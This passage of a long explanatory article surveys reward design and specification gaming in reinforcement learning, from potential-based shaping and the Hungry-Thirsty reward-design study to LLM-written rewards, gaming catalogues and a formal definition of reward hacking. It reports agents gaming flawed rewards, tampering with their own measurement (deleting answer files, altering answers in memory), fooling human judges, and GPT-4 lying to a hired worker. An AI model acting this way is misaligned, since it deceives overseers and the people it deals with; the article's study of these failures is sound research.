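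Setting the potential to zero at all three endings restores the 50% threshold. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the last step instead, but he later showed that this fails because the potential of the second-to-last state can then cause the same problem. Lunar Lander's program similarly replaces the final shaping reward with +100 or −100, so the craft keeps whatever points it gained on the way down.

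Grześ applies the rule to every state where an episode stops, including when a time limit cuts it off. The same state can therefore have a potential of zero in an episode that stops there and its usual potential in one that continues. However, a program that handles truncation correctly should keep the usual potential. It adds the estimated value of the next state to its target, and shaping has already lowered that estimate by Φ(s_N). This cancels the Φ(s_N) term in the last shaping reward, just as it would if the episode had continued.

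A potential of zero at the goal can make success look bad to an agent early in training. If the potential rises to 90 just before the goal and then drops to zero, the last step brings a shaping reward of −90, which far outweighs a prize of 10. Finishing is still the best policy, because an agent that waited just before the goal with γ = 0.99 would lose 0.9 points at every step, for a discounted total of 90, and never get the prize. But an agent that has not yet learned this may turn back. The designer can avoid the drop by subtracting 100 from every potential except the goal's, so that the potential rises to zero at the goal.

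### What shaping cannot do

Krakovna and colleagues describe the CoastRunners targets as shaping rewards that changed the best policy because they were not potential-based. That explains the circling, but the targets were also the game's only source of points. Making them potential-based would have removed the gain from circling without giving the boat a reason to finish, because with no other reward, every policy would have been equally good.

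A designer would first have to add a prize for finishing. In the worked example with γ = 0.99, the prize had to exceed 81 points for finishing to be worth more than circling in the lagoon. If a potential based on distance along the course replaced the targets, any positive prize would be enough, and the shaping would still guide the boat towards the finish.

Leike and colleagues likewise note that the grid boat race's reward function does not come from a potential. Here the intended behaviour is a loop. If Φ depends only on the boat's tile, a lap brings the boat back to the same potential, and the shaping rewards cancel. Counting laps in the state doesn't prevent this, because the potential must still return to zero at the end of the episode. Since every 100-step episode has the same total step penalty, all policies would then score −100.

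The arrow rewards therefore have to remain real rewards. One way to repair them is to subtract 3 points whenever the agent backs off an arrow tile. Moving back and forth would then return −100, while laps would still return 50. This changes the best policy, which the theorem is designed to prevent, but here the designer wants that change.

### Shields that grow back

The same mistake appeared in a more complicated game. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of battles between two small armies in the strategy game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit. Its designers rewarded the agents for damaging the health and shields of enemy units. But units of the Protoss race can regenerate their shields, so the agents could earn more reward by letting enemy shields refill and damaging them again.

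Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told *AI Finds A Way* that the agents learned to exploit this. When they could eliminate a Protoss unit, they instead let it recover its shields and then damaged it again.

Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shields, and each point of damage earns 1 point of reward. Killing it straight away earns 150. Letting its shields recover once before killing it earns 200, and letting them recover ten times earns 650. Killing the enemy therefore gives up all the reward the agents could still have collected from it. Without discounting, the best policy would be to keep the enemy alive for as long as possible and kill it just before time ran out, if the agents could do so safely.

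The designers could remove this incentive by subtracting a point for every shield point that grows back, which is equivalent to using the negative of the enemy's remaining health and shields as a potential. The cycle would then give no net reward, but winning the battle would need a separate one. The researchers patched the exploit, and their agents later found a way to break the simulator.

### Camping on the early levels of NetHack

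NetHack is a text-based game in which the player must retrieve an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and bring it back to the surface. Agents almost never manage this, so they would learn nothing if it were the only thing rewarded. Instead, researchers commonly use the game's score, which gives points for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending to new levels.

In a NetHack competition at NeurIPS 2021, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters. *AI Finds A Way* attributes this to the score being an imperfect measure of progress towards the amulet.

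The agents' skill probably matters too. Deeper levels are more dangerous, and death ends the game. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can expect 5,000 more points if it stays where it is, 8,000 more if it descends and survives the move, and none if it dies. Descending then raises its expected score only if it survives more than 62.5% of the time. A weak agent would be right to camp, much as a weak Road Runner agent may do better to repeat level one.

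A stronger agent might therefore leave the early levels even if the scoring stayed the same. But it would still be playing for points, and would go for the amulet only if that scored more than killing monsters elsewhere. The NetHack reward was also harder to improve than the StarCraft reward. It is easy to subtract points for regrown shields, but nobody has a reliable measure of how close a player is to retrieving the amulet.

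### The remedies proposed in 2016

OpenAI suggested three ways to avoid failures like the circling boat, besides designing reward functions more carefully. An agent could learn from demonstrations, from human feedback, or from experience with many similar games.

Demonstrations seemed promising because nearly all human players try to finish the race, so an agent that imitated them would do the same. But Kostrikov and colleagues later found that a common imitation method can give an agent more reward for looping on its way to the goal than for going straight there. Their agents did learn from human demonstrations once the program handled the ends of episodes correctly, so demonstrations can work, but designers still have to think about those endings.

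The following year, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published a paper on human feedback, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. OpenAI had suggested that a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the boat from circling, which is plausible because anyone watching the boat can see that it isn't racing. Feedback is less reliable when a failure is hard to see. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and a person judged its attempts on a screen. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

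A second weakness, according to Krakovna and colleagues, is that the program that learns a reward function from people's judgements may generalise badly to new situations, even if those judgements are correct. The agent can then exploit the program's mistakes. More feedback can correct these mistakes as they appear, so the method is most useful when people keep watching the agent during training, and riskier when they collect all the judgements beforehand.

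The third proposal, transfer learning, was to train an agent on many games and have it infer a "common sense" reward function for a new one. Since most races reward finishing, the agent would guess that CoastRunners should too. Clark and Amodei warned that an agent trained on many games with a small penalty for driving off the road might apply the same small penalty in a setting where leaving the road was far more serious. They also warned that a reward function stored in a neural network might give high rewards to strange situations that correspond to no sensible goal.

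This proposal seems to have had the least direct influence. The closest later development is large models trained on internet text and images, which learn a good deal of common sense about what people want. *AI Finds A Way* concludes from its more recent cases that these models have not solved the problem and can make existing failures worse.

Leike and colleagues describe another defence, which four of them had analysed with Marcus Hutter in a separate 2017 paper. If the reward is wrong in only a small share of states, an agent can limit the damage by choosing at random among options with a good enough reward, instead of always pursuing the highest. In CoastRunners, it might choose among all the ways of reaching a respectable score. If most of them involved racing, it would seldom end up in the lagoon. However, it would also give up some reward in games where the highest score does come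 from the best play.

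## The Hungry-Thirsty experiments: how people choose reward numbers

The calculations for the wolf and the CoastRunners boat took the reward values as given, but a designer has to choose them, usually by training an agent, watching the result and changing the numbers. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied how well this works. They surveyed practitioners, compared thousands of reward functions by computer and watched 30 experts design rewards for a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty.

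### The grid and its four numbers

Food lies in one corner of the grid and water in another, and walls block some moves. The agent can move in four directions, eat, or drink. It can eat only when it is at the food and isn't thirsty, and each meal keeps hunger away for one step. Drinking at the water ends its thirst, but at every later step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again. Every episode lasts 200 steps, so the agent cannot gain anything by ending it early.

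The true measure of performance is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. The designer sets four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the true measure beside the rewards that two of the experts, P23 and P25, chose.

| State | True measure | P23's reward | P25's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
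| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A designer could use the true measure as the reward, and every available algorithm could learn from it. But many of them learn faster with some reward for not being thirsty, because the agent has to drink before it can eat.

### What practitioners say they do

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the past year. Of these, 22 had refined their latest one by trial and error. For the first version, 15 had relied on intuition about how the agent would learn and 15 had reused a function that someone else had written, while only 10 had started from a performance objective. (They could give several answers.)

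Eighteen people had judged a reward by watching the trained agent, and 15 had done so by plotting a performance measure. Thirteen had changed the reward because performance had stalled, and seven had changed it to close a loophole they had caught the agent using. In this small sample, more people had changed a reward to help the algorithm learn than to correct the task.

### Does a reward that suits one algorithm suit another?

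For the computer experiment, Booth and colleagues set each of the four rewards to one of nine values between −1 and 1. They discarded combinations that plainly favoured drinking for ever, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each for 2,000 episodes and added up the true measure over all of training. Then they repeated the experiment with other discount factors and another learning rate, which sets how far each update moves an estimate.

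The resulting rankings hardly agreed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 between the rankings at discount factors (γ) of 0.99 and 0.8. Ignoring ties, this means that the two rankings put about 53.5% of reward pairs in the same order, close to the 50% expected by chance. With one reward function, agents averaged about 47 fed steps per episode at γ = 0.8 and 6 at γ = 0.99.

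To compare algorithms, the researchers took 107 reward functions that the experts had tried, all correct at least when food and water were close together. They trained agents with Q-learning, PPO, A2C and DDQN, a neural-network form of double Q-learning. Agreement was 0.25 between PPO and A2C and no higher than 0.13 for any other pair. In the most extreme case, DDQN agents collected 232,055 fed steps over training, while A2C agents collected 107. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C. The gap was still large, though smaller, as expected when the original case was picked as the most extreme of many.

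The low agreement between discount factors has several causes. Changing γ can change which policy is best, and some of the 5,196 reward functions expressed the wrong task, so the test mixes failures of the reward with failures of learning. Averages over ten runs are also noisy. In a retest with 1,000 runs, the apparent winner at γ = 0.8 lost to the winner at γ = 0.99.

That second reward function gave −0.05 whenever the agent was hungry and 0.5 whenever it wasn't. This is the true measure multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05, and a constant offset is harmless when every episode has the same length. The function did about as well as the apparent winner at γ = 0.5, but worse than a shaped reward at the higher learning rate. The unmodified true measure came first for both PPO and A2C. These results suggest that the performance of rewards close to the true measure depends less on the algorithm than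 that of heavily shaped ones, although the experiments weren't designed to test this.

### Thirty experts with an hour each

The 30 participants had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research, and 17 were PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. After each training run they could see graphs of the true measure and the return, and a map of where the agent had spent its time. On average they tried about four reward functions. All but one shaped the reward, although the task did not require it.

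Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each final reward function directly, so poor learning could not affect the result. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions led to the intended behaviour, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. In that second layout, 16 of the 30 experts (53%) had expressed the wrong task.

The researchers also checked whether experts had overfitted their reward functions, tuning them to one algorithm and its settings at the expense of others. They trained new agents on each expert's reward functions, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted an expert's final choice as overfitted if a reward function the expert had rejected beat it by at least 20,000 fed steps with any of the three algorithms. By this test, 15 of 22 experts (68%) had overfitted. P20, for example, rejected a reward function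 that led to 138,092 fed steps with DDQN and submitted one that led to 1,031.

The 68% depends on a lenient test. Over 5,000 training episodes, a difference of 20,000 fed steps is only four per episode, and a rejected reward had three chances to win. When the researchers compared averages over the three algorithms, the share fell to 46% (11 of 24). The 53% is more reliable because it comes from calculated policies.

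### Why trial and error misleads

Most experts (83%) set the numbers by ranking the four states from worst to best. P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, so it should get 1, and that being both was worst, so it should get −1. Only 30% mentioned how rewards would add up over time.

A rough calculation shows what this leaves out. Suppose the agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty and walks back, turning round early if it becomes thirsty on the way. The table gives the average number of steps per trip in each state, for the shortest and longest distances between water and food in the 4×4 grid. It also compares the total undiscounted reward for a trip with that for standing at the water and drinking for the same number of steps.

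| Per trip | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| P23's reward: trip / drinking | **8.5** / 6.9 | 6.6 / **8.6** |
| P25's reward: trip / drinking | **4.4** / 4.1 | −1.4 / **5.1** |

The bold figures mark the better policy. P23's reward works when the food is near, but when the food is far away, the agent does better by never leaving the water. The paper's own calculation gave the same result. P25's two totals for the near layout are too close for this rough method to show which policy is better. In the far layout, the −1 for being hungry and thirsty makes every trip a loss, which discourages the agent from setting out, as a heavy crash penalty discouraged the beginner wolf.

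P23 recognized that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water", but still gave that state a reward of 0.5 in the final reward function.

Experts can easily miss this fault when they watch agents train. The food and water moved each time an expert trained a new agent and were in opposite corners only a third of the time, so an expert who tested a reward function once would usually have seen it on an easier layout. The learning curve also came from a single algorithm. A reward for not being thirsty can make the curve rise sooner, because the agent learns to drink, even when the policy with the highest return never eats.

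### Recommendations and a score for checking rewards

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward function twice, once to state the task and once as an adjustable setting that helps a particular algorithm learn. Researchers can then judge every algorithm by the same measure without training them all on the same shaped reward. They also recommend guidance that focuses designers on the return, and tools that show how much each part of a reward contributes.

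Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, tested one such tool, a score that compares an expert's ranking of several examples of behaviour with the ranking by return. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs the two rankings order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs.

Suppose a car earns 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 50) = 4, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked. A person would probably prefer the parked car. If the person's ranking and the ranking by expected return agree on the other five pairs, the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. To correct the ranking through the crash penalty alone, the designer would have to raise it above 90.

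Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time unaided and 93% of the time with the score. In the Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, participants who saw this score also reported a 30% lower mental workload. The score requires an expert ranking, which in the Hungry-Thirsty study came from the true measure. Designers often don't have that measure.

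*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses such preferences to set the weights directly. Each answer rules out some weights, just as preferring the parked car rules out crash penalties below 90. Further questions narrow the remaining range.

### What happens when the agent gets stronger

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether stronger agents exploit a flawed reward more. They trained agents of different abilities on nine deliberately flawed reward functions, mainly by varying the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They measured both the reward each agent received and its performance on the intended task.

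The rewards were flawed in three ways. Some included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly, some used the wrong quantity to stand for what the designer wanted, and some measured the right quantity in too few places.

| Task | Flaw in the reward | Kind of flaw | Did true performance fall with larger networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalises acceleration too little | weights | no |
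| Traffic | penalises lane changes too little | weights | yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | uses average speed instead of commuting time | quantity | yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | measures speed only near a merge | coverage | yes, suddenly |
| COVID-19 policy | counts health too little | weights | no |
| COVID-19 policy | ignores political cost | quantity | yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid (Atari) | counts smooth movement too little | weights | no |
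| Riverraid (Atari) | rewards survival and penalises shooting | quantity | no |
| Insulin dosing | uses health risk instead of total cost | quantity | yes, gradually |

In the traffic task that rewarded average speed, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop their cars on the slip road. As an invented example, suppose 20 cars on the motorway travel at 30 metres per second, but slow to 28 while one car merges at 20. The average speed of all 21 cars is 27.6 if the car merges and 28.6 if it stops. Stopping was the better policy under this reward for the smaller networks too, but they had not found it.

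Pan and colleagues found that the flawed rewards correlated positively with true performance in most of the cases they checked, even for trained agents that were exploiting the flaw. A designer who compares the two early in training could therefore conclude that the reward is sound.

Greater ability was sometimes harmless or even helpful. Four of the nine flaws caused no drop as networks grew, and in the Riverraid task with a shooting penalty, larger networks flew better and scored more. But network size is only one kind of ability. In the other Riverraid task, longer training eventually lowered true performance, although larger networks had not. Some of the true measures are also debatable. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced patients' risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but the paper counts this as worse because the extra insulin costs more than the hospital visits it prevents.

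Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. Each detector they tested did little better than chance on at least one task.

### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used large language models, which generate text and program code, to write reward functions. Eureka, by Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues, was an early and influential example. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), Eureka works in rounds:

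1. The language model reads a description of the task and the environment's source code, then writes a batch of reward functions.
2. A standard algorithm trains an agent on each one.
3. The program keeps the reward function whose agent gets the best task score.
4. The language model receives a summary of how each part of that reward changed during training, and writes a new batch.

In one round on a task where a robot arm presses a button, the agent trained with the best of eight reward functions succeeded 89% of the time, while the agent trained with the worst never succeeded. The search is trial and error on a larger scale, and a person still has to supply a good way to score the task. But it keeps that score separate from the training reward, as Booth and colleagues recommend.

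Generated rewards can outperform a carefully tuned human one. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the method to teach a robot hand to turn an object in its fingers. In simulation, the best agent trained on a generated reward completed 5.48 rotations per episode, compared with 4.92 for the best agent trained on a human-written reward. The generated reward used 7 variables, while the human-written one used 66.

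The bonus for success and the penalty for ending early were essential. Eureka added a fixed success bonus to whatever reward the language model wrote, but these rewards vary so widely in scale that the same bonus can be negligible or overwhelming. Field and colleagues instead let the language model scale both the bonus and the penalty. Without this change, none of the five language models they tested produced an agent that completed even a fifth of a rotation per episode. With it, two succeeded, and all five did once the prompt also listed every available variable.

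The new agents turned the object faster but lost control of it sooner. Their best runs lasted 23 to 24 seconds on average out of a possible 30, compared with 27 for the human-written reward. The search chose rewards by the number of completed rotations and did not score hold time separately.

Language models also repeat a familiar human error when they write reward functions. *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a pushing task whose generated reward combines the object's distance from its target with a bonus for touching it. If the bonus is 10 per step of contact and γ = 0.99, maintaining contact forever yields a discounted return of 1,000, excluding the distance term. If finishing the task ended the episode, it would have to yield more than that for the agent to prefer it. The paper addresses this by defining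 a separate terminal reward.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found similar mistakes in grid worlds where an agent must fetch keys, open doors or avoid lava. Often the intermediate rewards together far outweighed the reward for finishing, or the language model misinterpreted the information the environment provided. They also warn that bonuses at every step can favour delaying the end of an episode, as in the pushing task.

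In a grid with lava, agents reached the goal 64% of the time with no added reward, 63% with a reward written by a human, and 38% with a reward that a language model wrote in a single attempt. Letting the model revise its reward after short training runs raised the 38% to 54%. Results varied widely between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. On a harder task with a key and a door, agents almost never succeeded without extra reward, but succeeded 98% of the time with the revised rewards.

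The revisions may have helped less than these figures suggest. When Wang and colleagues added the same warnings about common mistakes to the single-attempt prompt, none of six comparisons showed a statistically reliable benefit from revising. Much of the improvement seems to have come from telling the language model what to avoid.

These studies provide little evidence about whether generated rewards are overfitted in the way the experts' were. Field and colleagues and Wang and colleagues trained all their agents with PPO. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published search methods on 21 robot tasks, but used a single learning algorithm for each group of tasks.

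In that comparison, two of the researchers did check whether high-scoring agents behaved as intended, by rating video clips without knowing which method had produced them. In tasks where a humanoid had to walk or crawl, the agents in nine of 67 clips earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged the movement unnatural in all nine. The researchers then wrote two simple programs by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward. The fault therefore lay in the human-written benchmark reward, which the search had used to choose its winners.

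This supports Pan and colleagues' broader finding that optimising a flawed measure can produce high scores and bad behaviour. It does not test the sudden drops they reported, because the researchers did not vary the agents' ability. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

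## The catalogues of specification gaming and what they show

Pan and colleagues built the flaws into their rewards on purpose, but researchers found most known cases of specification gaming by accident, when they noticed an agent behaving oddly in an experiment about something else. For years they shared these stories in conversation, talks and blog posts. Since 2018, three collections have brought many of them together.

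### Three overlapping collections

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published a spreadsheet of 30 cases in April 2018. She combined several existing lists, set up a form for new submissions and decided herself whether each case fitted the definition. By April 2020 the list had grown to around 60, according to Krakovna and colleagues. A later copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, which includes a case from 2021, is about the same size. Most entries have a short description and a link to the original source, which may be a journal article, a video or a tweet.

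*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from people who work with evolutionary algorithms. These programs score a population of candidate designs, copy the best ones with small random changes, and repeat the process over many generations. The scoring rule, called the fitness function, serves the same purpose as a reward function. The organisers wrote to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32. The researchers who had run the experiments supplied the accounts and became co-authors.

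*AI Finds A Way*, from August 2026, covers the rest of AI as well. The team advertised for stories on social media and approached some researchers directly. The paper counts 16 of its 26 cases as new and takes the other 10 from papers, interviews and posts, sometimes after checking details with the people involved. It uses "new" loosely, since Chu and colleagues had published one of the 16 in 2017 and Krakovna's list already included it. In that case, CycleGAN, a program that turned aerial photographs into maps, hid the details of each photograph in the map as a faint pattern so that it could reconstruct the photograph later.

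The three collections overlap, so adding up their totals would count many cases twice. At least a dozen entries in the copy of Krakovna's list come from Lehman and colleagues, and at least five of the 26 cases in *AI Finds A Way* are also on the list. The collections also share contributors, since Krakovna, Lehman and Clune all worked on the 2026 collection.

It would also count cases that aren't gaming. Two of Lehman and colleagues' four categories cover solutions that exceeded expectations and results that resemble biology. Roughly a third of the cases in *AI Finds A Way* aren't gaming either. One is Move 37, the unconventional move that helped the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in a game of Go in 2016.

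### What the agents exploited

In the Lego task, the reward measured stacking by the height of one face of the red block. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the top face be above the bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. Both requirements are easy to overlook until one has seen the agent flip the block.

Lehman and colleagues describe similar gaps between a task and its score:

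| Task | What the score measured | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Move quickly over land | average speed over ten simulated seconds | tall, rigid creatures that fell over |
| Jump high | greatest height of the centre of gravity | tall towers that stood still |
| Jump high, second attempt | greatest height of the block that started lowest | a heavy head on a long pole, which somersaulted |
| Repair a faulty sorting program | whether the output was in order | a program that always returned an empty list |

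The two jumping rows come from one project, in which the researcher, Krcah, changed the score to rule out the towers. Some of the new creatures then scored nearly ten times as much as before. The real jumpers had cleared about 7 cm. A creature on a one-metre pole could raise its foot by most of a metre just by toppling over, so the new score still rewarded tall bodies more than jumping.

GenProg, the program that repaired the sorting code, found other loopholes. When its users limited the processor time a repaired program could use, it produced programs that slept forever and so used none, much as Murphy's program paused Tetris. In another test, GenProg's programs had to match correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files, after which every later program got full marks. Krakovna and colleagues call this kind of interference reward tampering, because the agent changes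 the thing that measures it.

An agent can also produce a false measurement without tampering with the measuring equipment. The simulated hand that hovered in front of an object succeeded because the human judges saw the scene from only one angle, and from that angle hovering looked like grasping.

Charles Ofria had the same trouble with an automatic test. He was studying small programs that copy themselves, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. He tested each mutant separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. But every test used the same inputs, and programs evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs. When Ofria varied the inputs, programs evolved that used their tricks for copying faster only some of the time. A program that used a trick half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could then copy itself faster in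 the main population. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking each family of programs during the experiment itself.

In other cases the agent exploits a bug in the game or simulator. A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary algorithm to play the Atari game Q\*bert, in which the player hops between platforms and avoids enemies. In one exploit, the agent lured an enemy into jumping off the edge with it, earned points for the enemy's death and repeated this until time ran out. Lehman and colleagues write that the game failed to count the jump as a lost life. *Specification Gaming Examples* says instead that the points were enough to win an extra life. On either account, dying had no lasting penalty.

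The second Q\*bert exploit was a bug unknown even to the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version. If the agent completed the first level in a particular order, the game did not advance to the second level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the agent kept gaining points. The best reported score rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million.

Simulated physics has similar faults. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved a controller to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that penalised large forces. The controller learned to apply a force that would have torn a real aircraft apart, but the number was too large for the simulator to store and came out as zero, which earned a perfect score.

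*AI Finds A Way* separates bad rewards from faulty environments but describes the boundary as fuzzy. In one case, OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with no edges, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. OpenAI added both boundaries to the space and a penalty for leaving it, so the case could fit either category. The seekers then learned to stand on a box and "surf" it over the hiders' walls, because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground.

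Specification gaming also happens outside simulators. Bird and Layzell (2002) tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, using real electronic parts. The target was 25,000 cycles per second, and they scored each circuit on two milliseconds of output, or 50 cycles at that rate. One circuit scored almost perfectly without oscillating steadily. It had become a radio receiver and was amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory.

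### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions: a proxy, on which the agent trains, and a true reward, which measures what the designer wants. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

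Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, but the proxy reward is 1 for a clean attic and 0 for the other rooms.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |

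The proxy favours the second policy and the true reward favours the first, so the pair is hackable.

Now suppose the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, leaving out only the kitchen. If the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, this proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair. Any switch that raises the proxy return raises it by at least 1, and the robot can lose at most 1 point elsewhere, for the kitchen.

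This guarantee fails when policies can act at random. A robot that cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing has 0.5 for both, so the proxy ranks it higher even though its true return is lower.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is nearly unavoidable. If the agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning one that can choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one reward is constant, so that every policy has the same return, or both rewards rank all policies identically. The paper's abstract mentions only the first case, but the theorem allows both. Potential-based shaping falls under the second case because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. An alive bonus of 1 per step is not constant in this sense, since the reward drops to 0 once the episode ends.

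The argument is short if the agent may toss a coin at the start of an episode and follow one of two policies throughout. If no single policy is best under both rewards, the pair is hackable, because the two rewards rank their best policies in opposite orders. The pair is also hackable if no single policy is worst under both. So suppose the rewards share a best policy and a worst policy, and rescale both so that the best scores 1 and the worst 0. Suppose another policy scores 0.6 on the proxy and 0.4 on the true reward. A fair coin toss between the best and worst policies scores 0.5 on both, so it ranks below that policy on the proxy and above it on the true reward. To rule out every such reversal, each policy must have the same score on both scales, and then the rankings are identical. Skalse and colleagues need a longer proof for policies that depend only on the current state, but they reach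 the same conclusion.

An imperfect reward can still lead to good behaviour. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0.1 for each of the other rooms. The pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning the other two earns 0.2. But the best policy under either reward is to clean all three rooms, so a robot that learns the best policy does what its owner wants. The theorem shows that a harmful switch between policies exists, but whether training makes that switch depends on the algorithm and the policy it starts from.

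The definition also counts differences too small to matter and policies that no agent would find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot rewarded for washing dishes that could in principle solve climate change, though doing so would earn it little reward. They describe their definition as arguably too strict and note that reward hacking has usually been avoidable in practice with some care. The theorem still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy are considered, but for any finite list of policies there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) narrows the set further and applies the definition to just two policies, the best one under the current proxy and a trusted reference policy.

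### A good algorithm or a bad specification?

The formal definition needs a true reward function, but people who report cases of gaming rarely have one, so they compare the agent's behaviour with what they intended. Krakovna and colleagues argue that an unexpected way to score highly shows a good algorithm if people are testing algorithms, but a bad specification if they want the task done.

A case from nuclear fusion supports both views. Researchers trained an agent to control the magnetic coils that hold plasma in place inside a reactor. Many physicists doubted that a neural network could match the controllers they had spent years refining. The agent kept the plasma stable, partly by using coils intended for another purpose. According to Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, the physicists were amazed but asked the team not to do it again, because it put the machine under heavy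 mechanical strain. The team removed those coils from the agent's control and retrained it. The agent had found a strategy that the experts had missed, but it did so under a reward that didn't account for wear on the machine.

Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum between Move 37 and the flipped block, and say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. The catalogues support this, because they classify two similar solutions differently. Lehman and colleagues include a six-legged robot that turned over and walked on its elbows, and they class this as a legitimate solution. *AI Finds A Way* describes the humanoid that slid along on its hips as similar, but lists it under exploited environments. In both experiments, the researchers had asked for as many different gaits as possible, including ones in which the feet never touch the ground, so neither solution seems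 to be cheating.

An independent check can sometimes distinguish a real solution from an exploit. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which uses a language model to write programs that search for solutions to mathematical problems, found larger cap sets (sets of points on a grid with no three in a line) than mathematicians had known. Anyone can verify that no three points line up. FunSearch also produced programs that found the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make the task easier. A check that the programs cannot reach confirms the cap sets and exposes the tampering. No comparable test exists for whether a walking robot or a racing boat does what its designer intended.

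### Anecdotes as evidence

None of the collections can show how often gaming happens. The call for *AI Finds A Way* was for cases where AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", so researchers whose agents had behaved as intended had nothing to send in. Without knowing how many experiments went as planned, nobody can turn 26 cases, or 60, into a rate. Lehman and colleagues offer an informed opinion, not based on a count, that a mismatch between the goal and the score is the most common way evolutionary algorithms surprise people.

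Selection can also make the catalogues undercount specification gaming. A flipped block or a circling boat is easy to spot on video, but an agent that gains a few per cent from a loophole may look normal, in which case no one reports it.

Some of the stories are unreliable. The list includes a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bump sensors at the back, but the only source is a tweet. Another entry describes an agent exploiting a bug to make a key reappear in Montezuma's Revenge, with a note that this may be a deliberate feature of the game. According to the list, the Road Runner agent died to avoid losing on level two, whereas Saunders and colleagues say it died to score more on level one. Checked collections also contain mistakes, such as the claim that CoastRunners was an Atari game.

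Press coverage has distorted at least one famous case. In 2023, newspapers reported that the language model GPT-4 had hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and had lied about being a robot. *AI Finds A Way* uses the full report of the test to correct this account. The researchers had suggested hiring someone, supplied the account and operated the web browser themselves. The model did choose the lie, telling the worker that it had a vision impairment.

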